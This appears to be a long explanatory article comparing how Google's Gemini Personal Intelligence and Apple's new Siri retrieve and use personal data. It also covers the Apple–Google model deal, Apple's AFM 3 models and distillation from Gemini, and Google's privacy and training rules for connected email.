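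The models have changed several times since January. According to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Google's announcements, by early December everyone could use Gemini 4 Hydrogen in the Gemini app and in Search. Pro and Ultra subscribers also had Gemini 4 Neon, and Ultra subscribers had Gemini 4 Carbon, the strongest of the three. Google's product page says that Personal Intelligence works with every model in the app's menu. Newer models may reason better about the data the engine retrieves, but they still depend on its search, because even a context window five times the size of Gemini 3's would hold less than half of the mailbox in the example.

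### Acting without a request

The biggest change since the launch is that Gemini can now offer information before the user asks a question. On 19 May, Google introduced Daily Brief for subscribers in the United States. The feature, which Google's release notes describe as "Powered by Personal Intelligence", draws on the user's connected apps and Gemini chats to produce a summary of the day. It lists immediate priorities and suggested next steps first, then longer-term goals.

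Daily Brief has no user request to work from, which was the most useful clue in the restaurant example, so it must judge from the data alone what the user would want to hear about. This also makes some of the listed faults harder to catch. If the model wrongly treats an application deadline as past, the morning summary may leave it out, and the user may miss an error they might have objected to if they had asked about the deadline.

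On the same day, Google announced Gemini Spark, an agent that can, for example, work through a user's files and email. Google first offered it to testers and to Ultra subscribers in the United States. The release notes don't describe Spark as powered by Personal Intelligence, but Venkatachary had called Personal Intelligence the technical foundation for more personal agents. Google has since renamed Spark to Tasks. According to *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026), it can book travel, make purchases and telephone businesses.

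Reports of its availability are hard to reconcile. The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) lists Spark as available in more than 160 countries from July, while Simons reported on 3 December that Tasks was expanding from six markets to 184 more. The earlier figure may cover only paying subscribers and the later one all users, because Tasks is also open to free users.

Europe still does not have access, according to both reports. Simons attributed this to the region's privacy rules, but The Next Web noted in September that Google had given no reason. When announcing the December expansion, Woodward said Google hoped to enable Tasks in Europe next.

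## How the new Siri finds and uses personal data

Siri AI also answers personal questions by retrieving the user's data, but it searches an index on the user's device, while Google searches data already on its servers. Apple combines this search with what is on the phone's screen and with actions inside apps, so Siri can send a message or create a route in Maps as well as give a written answer.

### The parts of the system

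Craig Federighi named the main parts at the June 2026 press talk that 9to5Mac covered:

- The **System Orchestrator** coordinates each request. It calls on the other parts and chooses which model to use.
- The **Spotlight Semantic Index** is a searchable catalogue of the user's personal content, such as messages, emails and photos.
- The **App Toolbox** gives Siri access to actions inside apps, such as sending a message or adding a song to a playlist.
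- **On-screen context** provides the onscreen awareness that Apple promised in 2024.
- The **World Knowledge Service** supplies public facts, including current events. Federighi said Apple had built it over many years and did not use Google Search as its foundation.

Models on the device also turn speech into text, read what is on the screen and produce Siri's voice.

Siri relies on the index to answer most personal questions, and Apple rebuilt that index for iOS 27. In Apple's *Keynote* (2026), Stacey Ford introduced the change by describing the frustration of searching for something you know is there and not finding it. After the update, the phone catalogues everything already on it, then adds new items "almost immediately". This speed matters because people often ask an assistant about a message that arrived an hour ago.

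Mike Rockwell combined several of the parts in one demonstration. With a photo of a rock arch on the screen, he asked where it was, and Siri identified a beach near Santa Cruz. He then asked "Where's Jeff's new place?" Jeff had sent the address but Rockwell had never saved it, so Siri had to find the message. Finally, he asked for directions to the arch with a stop at Jeff's, and Siri set up the route. This last request contained neither address, so Siri had to take one from the photo and the other from the message, then pass both to Maps.

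### Choosing between the device and the cloud

The orchestrator sends what Federighi called "a more sophisticated question" to Apple's servers. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said the goal is to match each request to the model that gives the best response with the least delay. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, the choice also depends on how much personal context the request needs. A user could not predict from these descriptions where a particular request will go.

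Apple uses its Private Cloud Compute servers to generate answers when Siri needs up-to-date information from the web, and to interpret pictures in the Camera app's new Siri mode. It reserves its strongest server model for complex reasoning and tasks that need several tools.

One of the keynote's demonstrations probably needed a server to process private data too. Justin Titi, another presenter, was planning a World Cup watch party and asked for Brazilian and Moroccan dishes. He then asked which dessert Maria, apparently his daughter, had mentioned, and Siri found her message about coconut cookies. A model on the phone could plausibly have done that. But Titi then asked Siri to combine everything into a menu, so the model that wrote the menu had to receive the information about the cookies. If the server model that suggested the dishes also wrote the menu, some of Maria's message went to the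 cloud.

According to Apple, the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox stay on the device. The device can send out the request, along with whatever data it has selected to help answer it. In its privacy statement of 14 September 2026, Apple says that Apple Intelligence is designed to identify "the data necessary to provide to a generative model", but it does not specify what that data includes. In the dessert example, it could be the two words "coconut cookies", the whole message, or the twenty messages around it.

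Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* lists audio, contacts and location among the data Siri may send to Apple, but that list may describe the older Siri.

Users can check which requests left the device if they have first turned on the Apple Intelligence Report in the Privacy & Security settings. The device then logs the requests it sends to Private Cloud Compute, and users can export the log as a file.

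### The mother's flight

In Apple's 2024 demonstration, the presenter was about to pick up her mother from the airport. She asked Siri when the flight would land and then what the lunch plan was. Her mother had emailed the flight details and mentioned the lunch reservation in a text message.

Apple has since replaced the software it showed that day. With the parts that Federighi described in 2026, the first question would probably go like this:

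1. A model on the phone turns the spoken question into text.
2. The orchestrator searches the Spotlight index for a flight connected with the user's mother. To do that it has to know who "Mom" is, perhaps from a label in the user's contacts.
3. The index returns the mother's email, and a model picks out the flight number and date.
4. The orchestrator uses the World Knowledge Service to look up the flight's current status.
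5. A model, probably on Private Cloud Compute, writes the answer.

The lookup in the fourth step needs only the flight number and the date. The email might also contain a booking reference and news about a cousin's divorce, but if Apple's selection works as intended, those details stay on the phone.

The second question needs no public facts, but the search is harder because Siri has to use the previous question to infer that the lunch plan involves the mother. If a single message contains the plan, a model on the phone may be enough. A thread with three suggestions and a change of mind would be better suited to a model in the cloud.

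The presenter also asked how long the drive from the airport to the restaurant would take. To answer, Siri needs the restaurant's address and a travel estimate from a maps service. Apple uses a similar question in a 2026 video for developers, in which Siri takes an event's location from the developer's app and estimates the drive time.

An early mistake would affect the later answers, as with the cancelled Lisbon hotel. If the mother also visited in the spring, Siri could find her older email and look up the wrong flight.

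### How other companies' apps become visible to Siri

The 2024 demonstration relied on Apple's own Mail and Messages apps. If the mother had used another messaging app, Siri could have searched the conversation only if that app's developer had made it available to Siri.

Developers use Apple's *App Intents* framework to describe an app's content and actions in a form that Siri can use. Each type of content, such as a message or a contact, is an entity, and each action is an intent. Developers match these to schemas, Apple's standard definitions of common things and tasks. The schema for sending a message, for example, has fields for the recipient and the text. Siri already has a model of what the schemas mean, so developers don't have to list the phrases that users might say.

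Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* uses the example of UnicornChat, a sample messaging app whose users chat with fictional unicorns. The developer adds the messages to the semantic index and marks the body of each message as searchable. A user can then ask for "the messages with Flare about movies", and Siri can find a message that names a film even if the message doesn't call it a movie.

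The developer also has to keep the index current, which includes removing entries for anything the user deletes. Otherwise, Siri could presumably find a plan the user had already deleted.

Some content is unsuitable for the index because there is too much of it, it changes too often, or it is on the developer's servers. For such content, Siri can pass the search to the app, which looks for matches itself. Apple demonstrates this in another developer video with a sample music app that indexes playlists but not individual songs. Siri can also open an app's own search screen and show the results there.

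Apple's *Platforms State of the Union* (2026) demonstrates Siri with an app for people who fold origami together. The presenter asked who was coming to origami night, and Siri named four people from the app's chat and found that Richard was thinking of bringing pizza. At that point Siri could read the messages but not reply to them. The presenter then matched the app's send function to Apple's schema and asked Siri to text Richard to request a vegetarian pizza. Siri asked for confirmation before sending the message.

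Apple tells developers that confirmations protect users from unintended side effects, "a known risk with Large Language Models". They could also help against the prompt injection attacks that the developer Simon Willison worried about, by letting the user stop a message that a stranger's email had prompted. But Siri may change a private calendar event without confirmation and ask only before changing one with other guests. Siri assumes content is private unless the developer marks it as shared or public, so if a developer fails to mark shared content, Siri could change it without warning the user.

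Developers can also give Siri records of what people do in their apps, which Apple calls donating. If a user regularly messages someone in UnicornChat, Siri may choose that app the next time the user asks to message that person. The system keeps these records in a temporary transcript and may ignore an app that donates too many.

### What Siri cannot see

The schemas cover a limited range of apps. Apple's *App schema domains* lists 13 areas that work with Siri: audio, calendar, camera, clock, files, mail, maps, messages, notes, phone, photos, reminders, and system and in-app search. Eight more, including books, web browsers and spreadsheets, work only in Shortcuts, Apple's automation app. No domain covers airline tickets, bank accounts or shopping orders. If the mother's flight details were only in an airline's app, its developer would have no obvious schema for them.

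In *Questions for App Intents & Siri Q&A* on Apple's developer forum, svoest asked whether developers could get around this. An Apple engineer replied that Siri AI can find only content that fits a supported schema, and that developers cannot define their own. This is partly for safety, because the schemas help the system decide when to ask for confirmation and what to allow while the phone is locked.

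In *IndexedEntities and Siri AI*, the developer of an app covering the Ohio State University campus reported that Siri searched the web when asked about buildings and their accessible entrances, even though the app had added them to Spotlight and a typed search there found them. The developer wanted a disabled user to be able to say "Orton Hall accessible entrance" and get the entrance already in the phone's index.

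An Apple employee answered that Siri cannot read a building's details to answer a question unless the developer builds an intent for that question. The developer replied that they had built the suggested setup, but it still did not work without a schema.

In the forum thread *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, a reply signed by Divya Ravi, an iOS engineer, instead recommended indexing content even when no schema matches it. But the campus developer's experience and the Apple engineer's answer to svoest suggest that indexing without a matching schema is not enough for Siri AI.

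An app can offer up to ten App Shortcuts, which are ready-made actions that Siri can run. It can also let Siri search inside the app when Siri's own search finds nothing. Neither option lets Siri reason about the app's content alongside the user's email and messages.

If a developer does nothing, Siri can still read the text on the screen, but Apple says this is "limited to exactly what's in the pixels". If an album is open in a music app, for example, Siri may be unable to play the third track or name an artist whose name isn't showing.

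### How the design compares with Google's

When Apple announced Siri AI, Android Authority's *Siri's big Apple Intelligence upgrades sound a whole lot like Gemini* (2026) described it as more or less Gemini built for iOS. The two systems have similar feature lists, but they work on different data and in different places.

| | Siri AI | Personal Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Where the search runs | On the user's device | On Google's servers |
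| Main personal data | Messages, email, photos, notes and calendar | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search and YouTube history |
| What is on the screen | Part of the same system | A separate ability of the Gemini app |
| Other companies' apps | Developers match their apps to Apple's schemas | Google adds connections to chosen services |
| New or changed items | Searchable almost immediately, according to Apple | May take days to affect answers, according to Google |
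| Actions | In Apple's apps and others that fit the schemas | Few at launch; bookings and a separate agent since |

Searching on the device lets Apple use text messages without first collecting them on a server. It also limits the feature to recent Apple hardware and to data stored on the device or supplied by an app.

Different kinds of data suit different questions. Messages mostly record what other people told the user, so they are useful for finding an address or a recommendation. Apple gives the example of a driver asking which trailhead a friend suggested. Search and viewing histories better show the user's interests, including ones they never mentioned to anyone. That helps with open requests, such as planning a weekend away, but also gives the model more chances to draw the wrong conclusion. Both assistants can use email and photos, so someone who reads Gmail in Apple's Mail app could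 probably find the same hotel booking with either one.

Apple designed Siri AI to act in apps from the start, while Personal Intelligence began mainly as a way to improve chat answers. In his review *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) rates Apple's models below the competition but counts Siri's access to apps and personal context among the advantages no other company can match. Google has since narrowed the gap with its OpenTable connection and Gemini Tasks.

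Apple's Call Context is a more limited counterpart to Google's Daily Brief. When someone calls an airline, for example, it can find the confirmation code in Mail and show it during the call.

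## What Apple took from Google's Gemini

Apple built the software that searches a user's messages and acts inside apps. Google contributed to the models behind Siri AI, but the companies' descriptions of its role seem to conflict. In January 2026, they announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini. In June, according to 9to5Mac, Craig Federighi told reporters that "the amount of the Google Assistant we use is none."

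Both statements can be true, because Federighi was talking about the assistant and the January announcement was about the models. Neither company has published a full account of how Apple's models were made, so it is harder to tell how much of Gemini is in them.

### The joint statement

In the statement Google published on 12 January, the companies mentioned Google's "cloud technology" alongside Gemini and said that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute. They did not disclose the price, the contract length, which Gemini models were involved, or whether Apple could still buy models from other companies.

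They also didn't define "based on." Apple could have adjusted Gemini's weights, the parameter values that training produces, in which case Siri would run on a modified Gemini. Apple could also have trained its own models on Gemini's answers, or borrowed Google's methods and done the rest itself.

"Cloud technology" was also vague, but Apple partly explained it in June. Apple trained the models on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and runs the most capable one on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud.

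Even this short statement was more than some people had expected. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman had predicted in November 2025 that neither company would ever discuss the partnership publicly, as quoted in iDrop News' *Will Siri Really Be ‘Powered by Gemini’?*

### Why Apple chose Google

By July 2025 Apple was evaluating models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as possible replacements for its own. Bloomberg reported this at the time, according to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, which gathers the press reports on the deal.

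Apple said it chose Google's technology because it was "the most capable foundation" for Apple's models. PhoneArena's *Apple's deal to use Gemini to power the new version of Siri* reports that Apple repeated this almost word for word on its next earnings call. Apple has not published the evaluation behind that judgement, so outsiders can't tell what it measured. Siri needs a model that is fast and inexpensive to run as well as capable, and the three companies may have offered very different terms.

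Hamza Mudassir, who teaches strategy at the University of Cambridge, suspected that control over data also mattered. *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple* (Kahn and Nolan, 2026) reports his speculation that Google, which owns its cloud, could offer guarantees on privacy and intellectual property that OpenAI and Anthropic perhaps could not. Apple did later put its most capable model in Google's data centres.

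OpenAI may also have dropped out. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly walked away from Apple* (2026) cites a Financial Times report in which someone close to OpenAI said it had made "a conscious decision" in autumn 2025 not to become Apple's custom model provider, because it preferred to concentrate on its own devices. A company that has just lost a contract has good reason to say it never wanted it, but if the account is right, Apple may have chosen from fewer suppliers than the three it started with.

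### The reported terms

Apple and Google have confirmed their multiyear deal, but almost everything else about its terms comes from unnamed sources.

On 5 November, Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) was the first to report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters, citing people with knowledge of the talks. The companies announced the deal two months later but had not disclosed the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026), so the $1 billion is still unconfirmed. If that figure is right, Apple pays about 67 cents a year for each of the roughly 1.5 billion iPhone users that Kahn and Nolan count.

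The Financial Times reported that the deal is a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times and Bloomberg put the total at several billion dollars, which would be consistent with $1 billion a year over several years. Apple and Google have not confirmed either point.

Kahn and Nolan report that the partnership is not exclusive, and Apple's actions support this. An Apple spokesperson said in January that the company's agreement with OpenAI would continue, and in June Apple announced that developers could use other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, through the same framework as Apple's own.

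At 1.2 trillion parameters, the Google model would have been eight times the size of Apple's own 150-billion-parameter cloud model. The Keyword, summarising Bloomberg's report, says Apple meant to use Google's model for Siri's "summarizer and planner functions", which pull information together and work out how to carry out a complex task. Apple's own models would continue to handle other features.

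But Siri AI may never have used the 1.2-trillion-parameter model. In January, Bloomberg described two Google-based models. The one with 1.2 trillion parameters was to run on Apple's servers and power the Siri update planned for iOS 26.4. A more capable one would follow with iOS 27 and might run on Google's servers. Apple didn't release the new Siri with iOS 26.4, and it has not published the size of any server model behind the version it released in September. Articles that say Siri AI uses a 1.2-trillion-parameter model are relying on a report about an earlier plan.

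It is also unclear how long Apple means to depend on Google. According to Reuters' *Apple to use Google’s AI model to run new Siri* (2025), Bloomberg described Gemini as a stopgap until Apple's own systems were ready. Apple was working on a 1-trillion-parameter cloud model that it hoped to have ready as early as 2026, according to MacTrast's *Apple’s Upcoming More Capable Siri to Be Powered By Google’s Gemini*. In January, Tim Cook told investors that Apple's separate AI work would not replace Gemini in the new Siri, according to PhoneArena's account of the call. The models Apple announced in June carry its name but came out of the collaboration, so neither description fits them exactly.

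### The five models

The third generation of Apple Foundation Models, AFM 3, has five members. Apple describes them in a technical post from June 2026.

| Model | Where it runs | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Everyday text and image requests |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On newer devices with more memory | Siri's new voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips | Most requests that need a server |
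| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Private Cloud Compute, on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning, tasks that need several tools |

AFM 3 Core needs a device with 8 GB of memory and Core Advanced needs one with 12 GB, according to iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini*. In June, the 12 GB requirement limited Core Advanced to the iPhone 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max and Air, along with some recent Macs and iPads. People with other supported iPhones could use Siri AI, but not the features that depend on the larger model.

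Core, one of the two on-device models, is dense, so it uses all 3 billion of its parameters to produce every token. The other, Core Advanced, is sparse and uses only some of its parameters at a time.

### Fitting 20 billion parameters on a phone

The space a parameter takes up depends on how precisely the device stores it. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the 20 billion parameters of Core Advanced would need 10 GB. A phone with 12 GB of working memory can't hold a 10 GB model alongside the operating system and open apps. The 1 to 4 billion parameters that are active at any time would need only 0.5 to 2 GB.

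Most sparse models save computing power but not memory. The usual design is a mixture of experts, in which the model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in memory.

A phone has far more flash storage, where it keeps photos and apps, than working memory, but flash is much slower. If flash delivers 3 GB a second and each new token needs 1 GB of different experts, the model can produce at most three tokens a second, which is slower than most people read.

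Apple's design avoids this by keeping the same experts for many tokens:

1. The full model stays in flash storage.
2. When a prompt arrives, a small block that is always active reads it and selects a set of experts.
3. The device copies those experts into working memory, where they join the "shared experts" that the model uses for every prompt.
4. Together they form a smaller dense model, which starts writing the answer.
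5. From time to time the small block selects again, and the device replaces any experts that the model no longer needs.

Julien Simon, who writes the newsletter The AI Realist, measured this on a MacBook Pro and found that the model selects experts about every 32 tokens (*Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, 2026). In the example above, loading 1 GB takes a third of a second, or about a hundredth of a second per token when spread over 32 tokens. The real delay should be shorter, because the shared experts stay in memory and the device only fetches the others.

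Apple also varies the number of active parameters by task. Siri's voices and dictation, for example, use 1 billion. The drawback of the design is that if an answer takes an unexpected turn, the model may have to write a few dozen tokens with unsuitable experts.

Simon could see the size of the model's files, though he did not open them because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering. The experts take up 4.95 GB. Divided among 20 billion parameters, that is about 2 bits each, half of what the example assumed. Two bits can represent only four values, so Apple has to round the parameters heavily. To limit the damage, it uses quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it.

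Shortly after a long request, Apple's model and its two accompanying safety models held 2.0 GiB of memory, including 0.7 GiB for the safety models. A conventional open model of the same class held about 15 GiB.

Apple already had the basic idea behind the design. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* points out that the technique, instruction-following pruning, comes from a paper Apple's researchers submitted in January 2025. Apple and Google announced their deal a year later.

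### Learning from Gemini's answers

Google contributed most clearly to the training. According to MacRumors, Apple's Amar Subramanya told reporters that the four models built for Apple's chips were trained on proprietary data with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Frontier models are a company's most capable models.

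Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The stronger model is the teacher and the other, usually smaller, is the student. In the simplest version, the teacher answers many requests and the student learns to produce similar answers. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) describes Apple asking Gemini to carry out tasks and explain its reasoning, then training a smaller model on the answers and the reasoning. The reasoning helps because it gives the student a method it can use on other requests.

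A student can learn more from the teacher's probabilities than from its text alone. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then choosing one. Suppose that both models have to continue the sentence "Your mother's flight has been", and that only three words are possible:

| Next word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| delayed | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| cancelled | 0.2 | 0.4 |
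| diverted | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where p is the teacher's probability for a word and q is the student's:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here it comes to 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.18. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring this number closer to zero, which it reaches when the two columns match. If the student were trained only on the teacher's sentence, it would learn that the next word was "delayed". From the probabilities it also learns that "cancelled" was a reasonable alternative, twice as likely as "diverted".

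Apple has not disclosed whether it used Gemini's text, its probabilities or both, though it may have had access to both. In March 2026 The Information reported that Apple had "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres and could use it to make smaller models. Customers who use a model over the internet usually get little more than its text. The report relies on one person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. Apple has not confirmed it, but it fits what Subramanya said three months later.

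Google built Gemini for chatbots and business software, which do not always match Apple's plans for Siri, according to The Decoder's account of the same report. Apple can make its distilled model differ from Gemini by choosing which tasks to give Gemini during distillation and by training the distilled model further on Apple's own data.

### Does Siri run on Gemini?

People who followed the June announcement closely disagreed about whether Apple built its models from Google's. iDrop News wrote that Apple's models "were built entirely independently of Gemini", though it also called them cousins of Gemini. Macworld's *How much Gemini is really inside Siri AI?* (2026) concluded that Apple seems to have started with Google's models, rebuilt them for its own chips and retrained them. MacStories described the cloud models as Apple's own, refined with data from Google's models.

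Federighi's remarks are consistent with all three. He ruled out the Gemini app, the models that Google's customers use, and the infrastructure on which Google runs those models. But as Macworld noticed, he did not say that Apple had built its own models without Gemini. According to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*, Apple said in that day's keynote that it had developed these models with Google, using the technologies behind the Gemini family.

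Subramanya also didn't say that distillation was all Apple took. MacRumors summed up Google's contribution as "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", and *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* later attributed those words to Subramanya. His own word, "refined", suggests that Gemini's outputs improved existing models, but it doesn't indicate where those models came from.

That depends on the "common initial foundation" that Apple says all five models shared before specialising. It could be a trained model that Apple adapted in five ways, or just a shared set of data and methods. Apple does not explain which it was, or whether any of it came from Gemini. Apple used Google's TPU chips for this stage of training, but companies can rent those chips to train any model.

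The models' designs suggest that they came from Apple. Core Advanced uses Apple's pruning technique, and AFM 3 Cloud is an upgraded version of a design that Apple introduced in 2025. Gemini's weights would not fit directly into either model, because weights are specific to an arrangement of layers and connections. But engineers can convert a trained model to a new design and continue training it, so the designs are evidence against a simple copy but do not rule out a conversion.

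Simon also found evidence for the opposite conclusion. Core Advanced divides text into tokens using the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, a Google model whose weights are public. Developers who start from an existing model normally keep its vocabulary, because the model has learned a separate set of values for each entry. But a shared vocabulary also helps with distillation, because developers can compare the student's probabilities with the teacher's token by token. Apple could also have adopted Google's vocabulary because it was available and worked well. Simon calls the shared vocabulary the one part of Google's contribution that outsiders can measure.

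Of the five models, AFM 3 Cloud Pro is the most likely to be a version of Gemini. Subramanya described the training of only the other four. He said Cloud Pro's quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models", and Apple has published almost nothing about its design. Federighi's denial would still be accurate if Google had made a version of Gemini exclusively for Apple, which is close to what Bloomberg had reported. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* calls Cloud Pro "essentially Google's standard model", probably with different training data. That is hard to reconcile with Federighi's denial, and the Macworld article that 9to5Mac summarises does not go that far.

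Apple most likely designed the four smaller models and trained them partly on Gemini's outputs, while Cloud Pro is probably closer to Gemini and may be a customised version of it. If so, Siri uses an Apple model that learned from Gemini when it answers a request on the phone, but may use something very like Gemini itself when it sends a difficult request to Cloud Pro. A technical report that named the source of the common foundation could show that this interpretation is wrong.

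In August, TechCentral.ie's *Gemini technology won’t be directly built into Siri AI* (2026) reported that the cooperation was limited to developing the underlying models and to training methods. This excludes Google's assistant and search, which Federighi had also ruled out, but "developing the underlying models" could still include giving Apple the weights.

### How much better the models are

Apple compared the new models with its 2025 models. In-house graders judged the answers on qualities such as truthfulness, presentation and how well they followed instructions. In side-by-side tests, the graders compared the old and new models' answers to the same prompt. The last column below shows the remainder, presumably cases where the graders had no preference.

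| Model and type of request | Preferred the new model | Preferred the 2025 model | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% |

When graders had a preference, they chose AFM 3 Cloud, the server model, in 88% of text comparisons. They chose AFM 3 Core, the small on-device model, in 66% of text comparisons and more than 61% of those for image requests. Cloud therefore improved much more than Core.

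These are large gains for one year, but they don't show how much Google contributed. Apple also trained its models more, changed their designs and expanded the later stages of training, in which models learn from examples and rewards. To measure the effect of Gemini's outputs, Apple would have to compare its models with versions trained without those outputs, and it has published no such comparison.

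Graders also scored answers one at a time. Overall satisfaction was about 36% higher for AFM 3 Cloud than for its predecessor, and on text it was about 10% higher for Cloud Pro than for Cloud. On mathematics, Cloud Pro scored 14% higher than Cloud. These are relative improvements, and Apple does not give the underlying scores, so a 10% improvement could mean a rise from 50 to 55 or from 80 to 88.

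Speech is easier to judge because Apple published the scores. Listeners rated Siri's new voice 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the existing one, and the gap was wider for casual language, such as a text message read aloud. For dictation, graders preferred Core Advanced 44.7% of the time and the old system 17.6% of the time.

None of these tests compares Apple's models with Gemini. A model could beat Apple's 2025 server model almost every time and still be well behind Google's best, particularly if the 2025 model was weak. Subramanya did compare Cloud Pro with Gemini but gave no figures. Apple also ran the tests before the release, on models it was still improving.

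Outsiders can test Core Advanced, since any script on a suitable Mac running macOS 27 can call it. Simon gave it 20 maths problems, and it finished last of four models, though it used about a third as much energy as the best open model he ran. The test was small, and maths is a poor guide to Siri's usual work. Apple advises developers not to use its on-device model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning.

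In June Apple promised updated evaluations and benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer", but it does not appear to have published the report by early December. The year before, Apple (2025) released its technical report on 17 July, about five weeks after announcing the models.

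## Where personal data goes and who can read it

A heart clinic emails a patient the details of an appointment, and the patient later asks an assistant when it is and how to get there by bus. The patient reads their Gmail in Apple's Mail app, so the Gemini app and Siri AI can both find the email. They would probably give similar answers, but Google normally keeps a record of the exchange, while Apple has designed its servers not to.

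Because Google runs Gmail, it has a user's email whether the user asks Gemini or Siri about it, so asking Siri keeps only the question from Google.

### The request in the Gemini app

The Gemini app can't search a user's email until the user connects Google Workspace, and Venkatachary says all such connections are off by default. Users connect services in groups, so connecting Gmail also connects Calendar, Drive, Docs, Chat and Meet. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* now also lists Contacts and Google Wallet, including details of any bank accounts linked to Wallet. Google warns there that the data may relate to race, religion and health.

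When the patient asks the question, Google's software finds the email and passes it to the model. Google encrypts the email in storage and in transit between its systems. That protects it from someone who steals a disk or taps a cable, but not from Google, whose software has to read the email to answer. Google's rules determine what happens to the email after that.

To plan the bus journey, the Gemini app can send the clinic's address to Maps, which handles it under Google's general privacy policy. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the app saves the phone's location as a general area of more than 3 square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. The saved chat may still name the clinic.

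Google saves the chat if the Keep Activity setting is on, which is the default for adults. The same setting lets Google train its models on saved chats. According to Google's setup instructions, Personal Intelligence doesn't work unless Keep Activity is on. In August 2026, the privacy notice still listed Workspace, which includes Gmail, among the connections that need the setting. Users who want Gemini to search Gmail therefore have to let Google train on their saved chats.

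### What Google trains on

Google promises not to train directly on a user's Gmail inbox, photo library or Drive files. But it does train its models on the user's prompts, the app's responses, and the summaries, excerpts and inferences that helped produce those responses. Google acknowledges that if an email is short or particularly relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file". The clinic's email is both, so Google could train on its full text even though it doesn't train directly on the inbox.

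This makes the promise narrower than it sounds. It excludes from training the thousands of emails the user never asks about. The emails that do reach training are those used to answer a question, which are often the ones that matter most to the user.

Woodward wrote that Google filters or obfuscates personal data in a conversation before training on it. In the minivan example, Woodward wrote, "we don't train our systems to learn your license plate number". The aim is to teach the model that it can find a plate number when someone asks for one. In the clinic example, a filter might replace the date and the clinic's name with placeholders, and the model could still learn to search the user's email when asked about an appointment.

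Filtering can miss identifying details. A chat with no name in it may still mention a rare illness and a small town, which together could identify the patient.

On its help page, Google mentions differential privacy as another method it may use. This limits how much one person's data can affect the result of a calculation, such as a trained model. Take two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in whether they include the patient's chats. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

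P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, including the patient's chats can increase the probability of any result by at most about 11%. At ε = 5, it can make a result up to about 148 times as likely, which is a very weak guarantee. Google gives no value for ε on the page. It promises only to reduce personal information or to use a technique like this one, and it makes an exception for dealing with abuse or harm. Outsiders can't tell how well either method protects the clinic's email.

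Google also advises users not to connect apps that contain personal or confidential information they wouldn't want it to use for training. This advice is hard to follow because almost every mailbox contains such information, and users can't connect only part of a mailbox.

### The same email in three Google products

Google's rules for a user's email depend on where the user asks about it. *Google Addresses Privacy Concerns Around Gemini in Gmail* (Shein, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Blake Barnes, who leads the Gmail product, assured users that Google does not train its AI on their personal Gmail data. Barnes was describing the Gemini features inside Gmail. Google makes the same promise in *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, but adds an exception for people who share their Workspace data with the Gemini app or with Search for Personal Intelligence.

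| Where the patient asks | Training | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini inside Gmail | Google does not train on the email | Google does not use the email |
| The Gemini app, with Workspace connected | Google may train on excerpts or the whole email | Google said in August that it did not use chats |
| AI Mode in Search, with Workspace connected | Google may train on data the patient shares | Google may use data the patient shares |

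Google's revised privacy policy explicitly allows it to personalise ads with information that people share through Personal Intelligence. The policy took effect on 16 October, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026). *Google makes a privacy policy exception* (Sood, 2026) explains that Google doesn't use Gmail, Drive or Photos content for targeted ads by default, but connecting those apps to certain services can change that. Data may remain in the user's Search history even after they disconnect the apps.

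Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* gives Search as its example of such a service. It is less clear whether the exception also covers the Gemini app. In its August notice, Google promised to tell users clearly if it began using their Gemini chats for ads.

### How long Google keeps the chat

Google deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. It keeps temporary chats, and chats held while Keep Activity is off, for 72 hours. It does not train on them unless the user sends feedback about a chat held with Keep Activity off. Staff may still look at these chats for safety reasons, and Google may use them to create anonymised data for improving its services.

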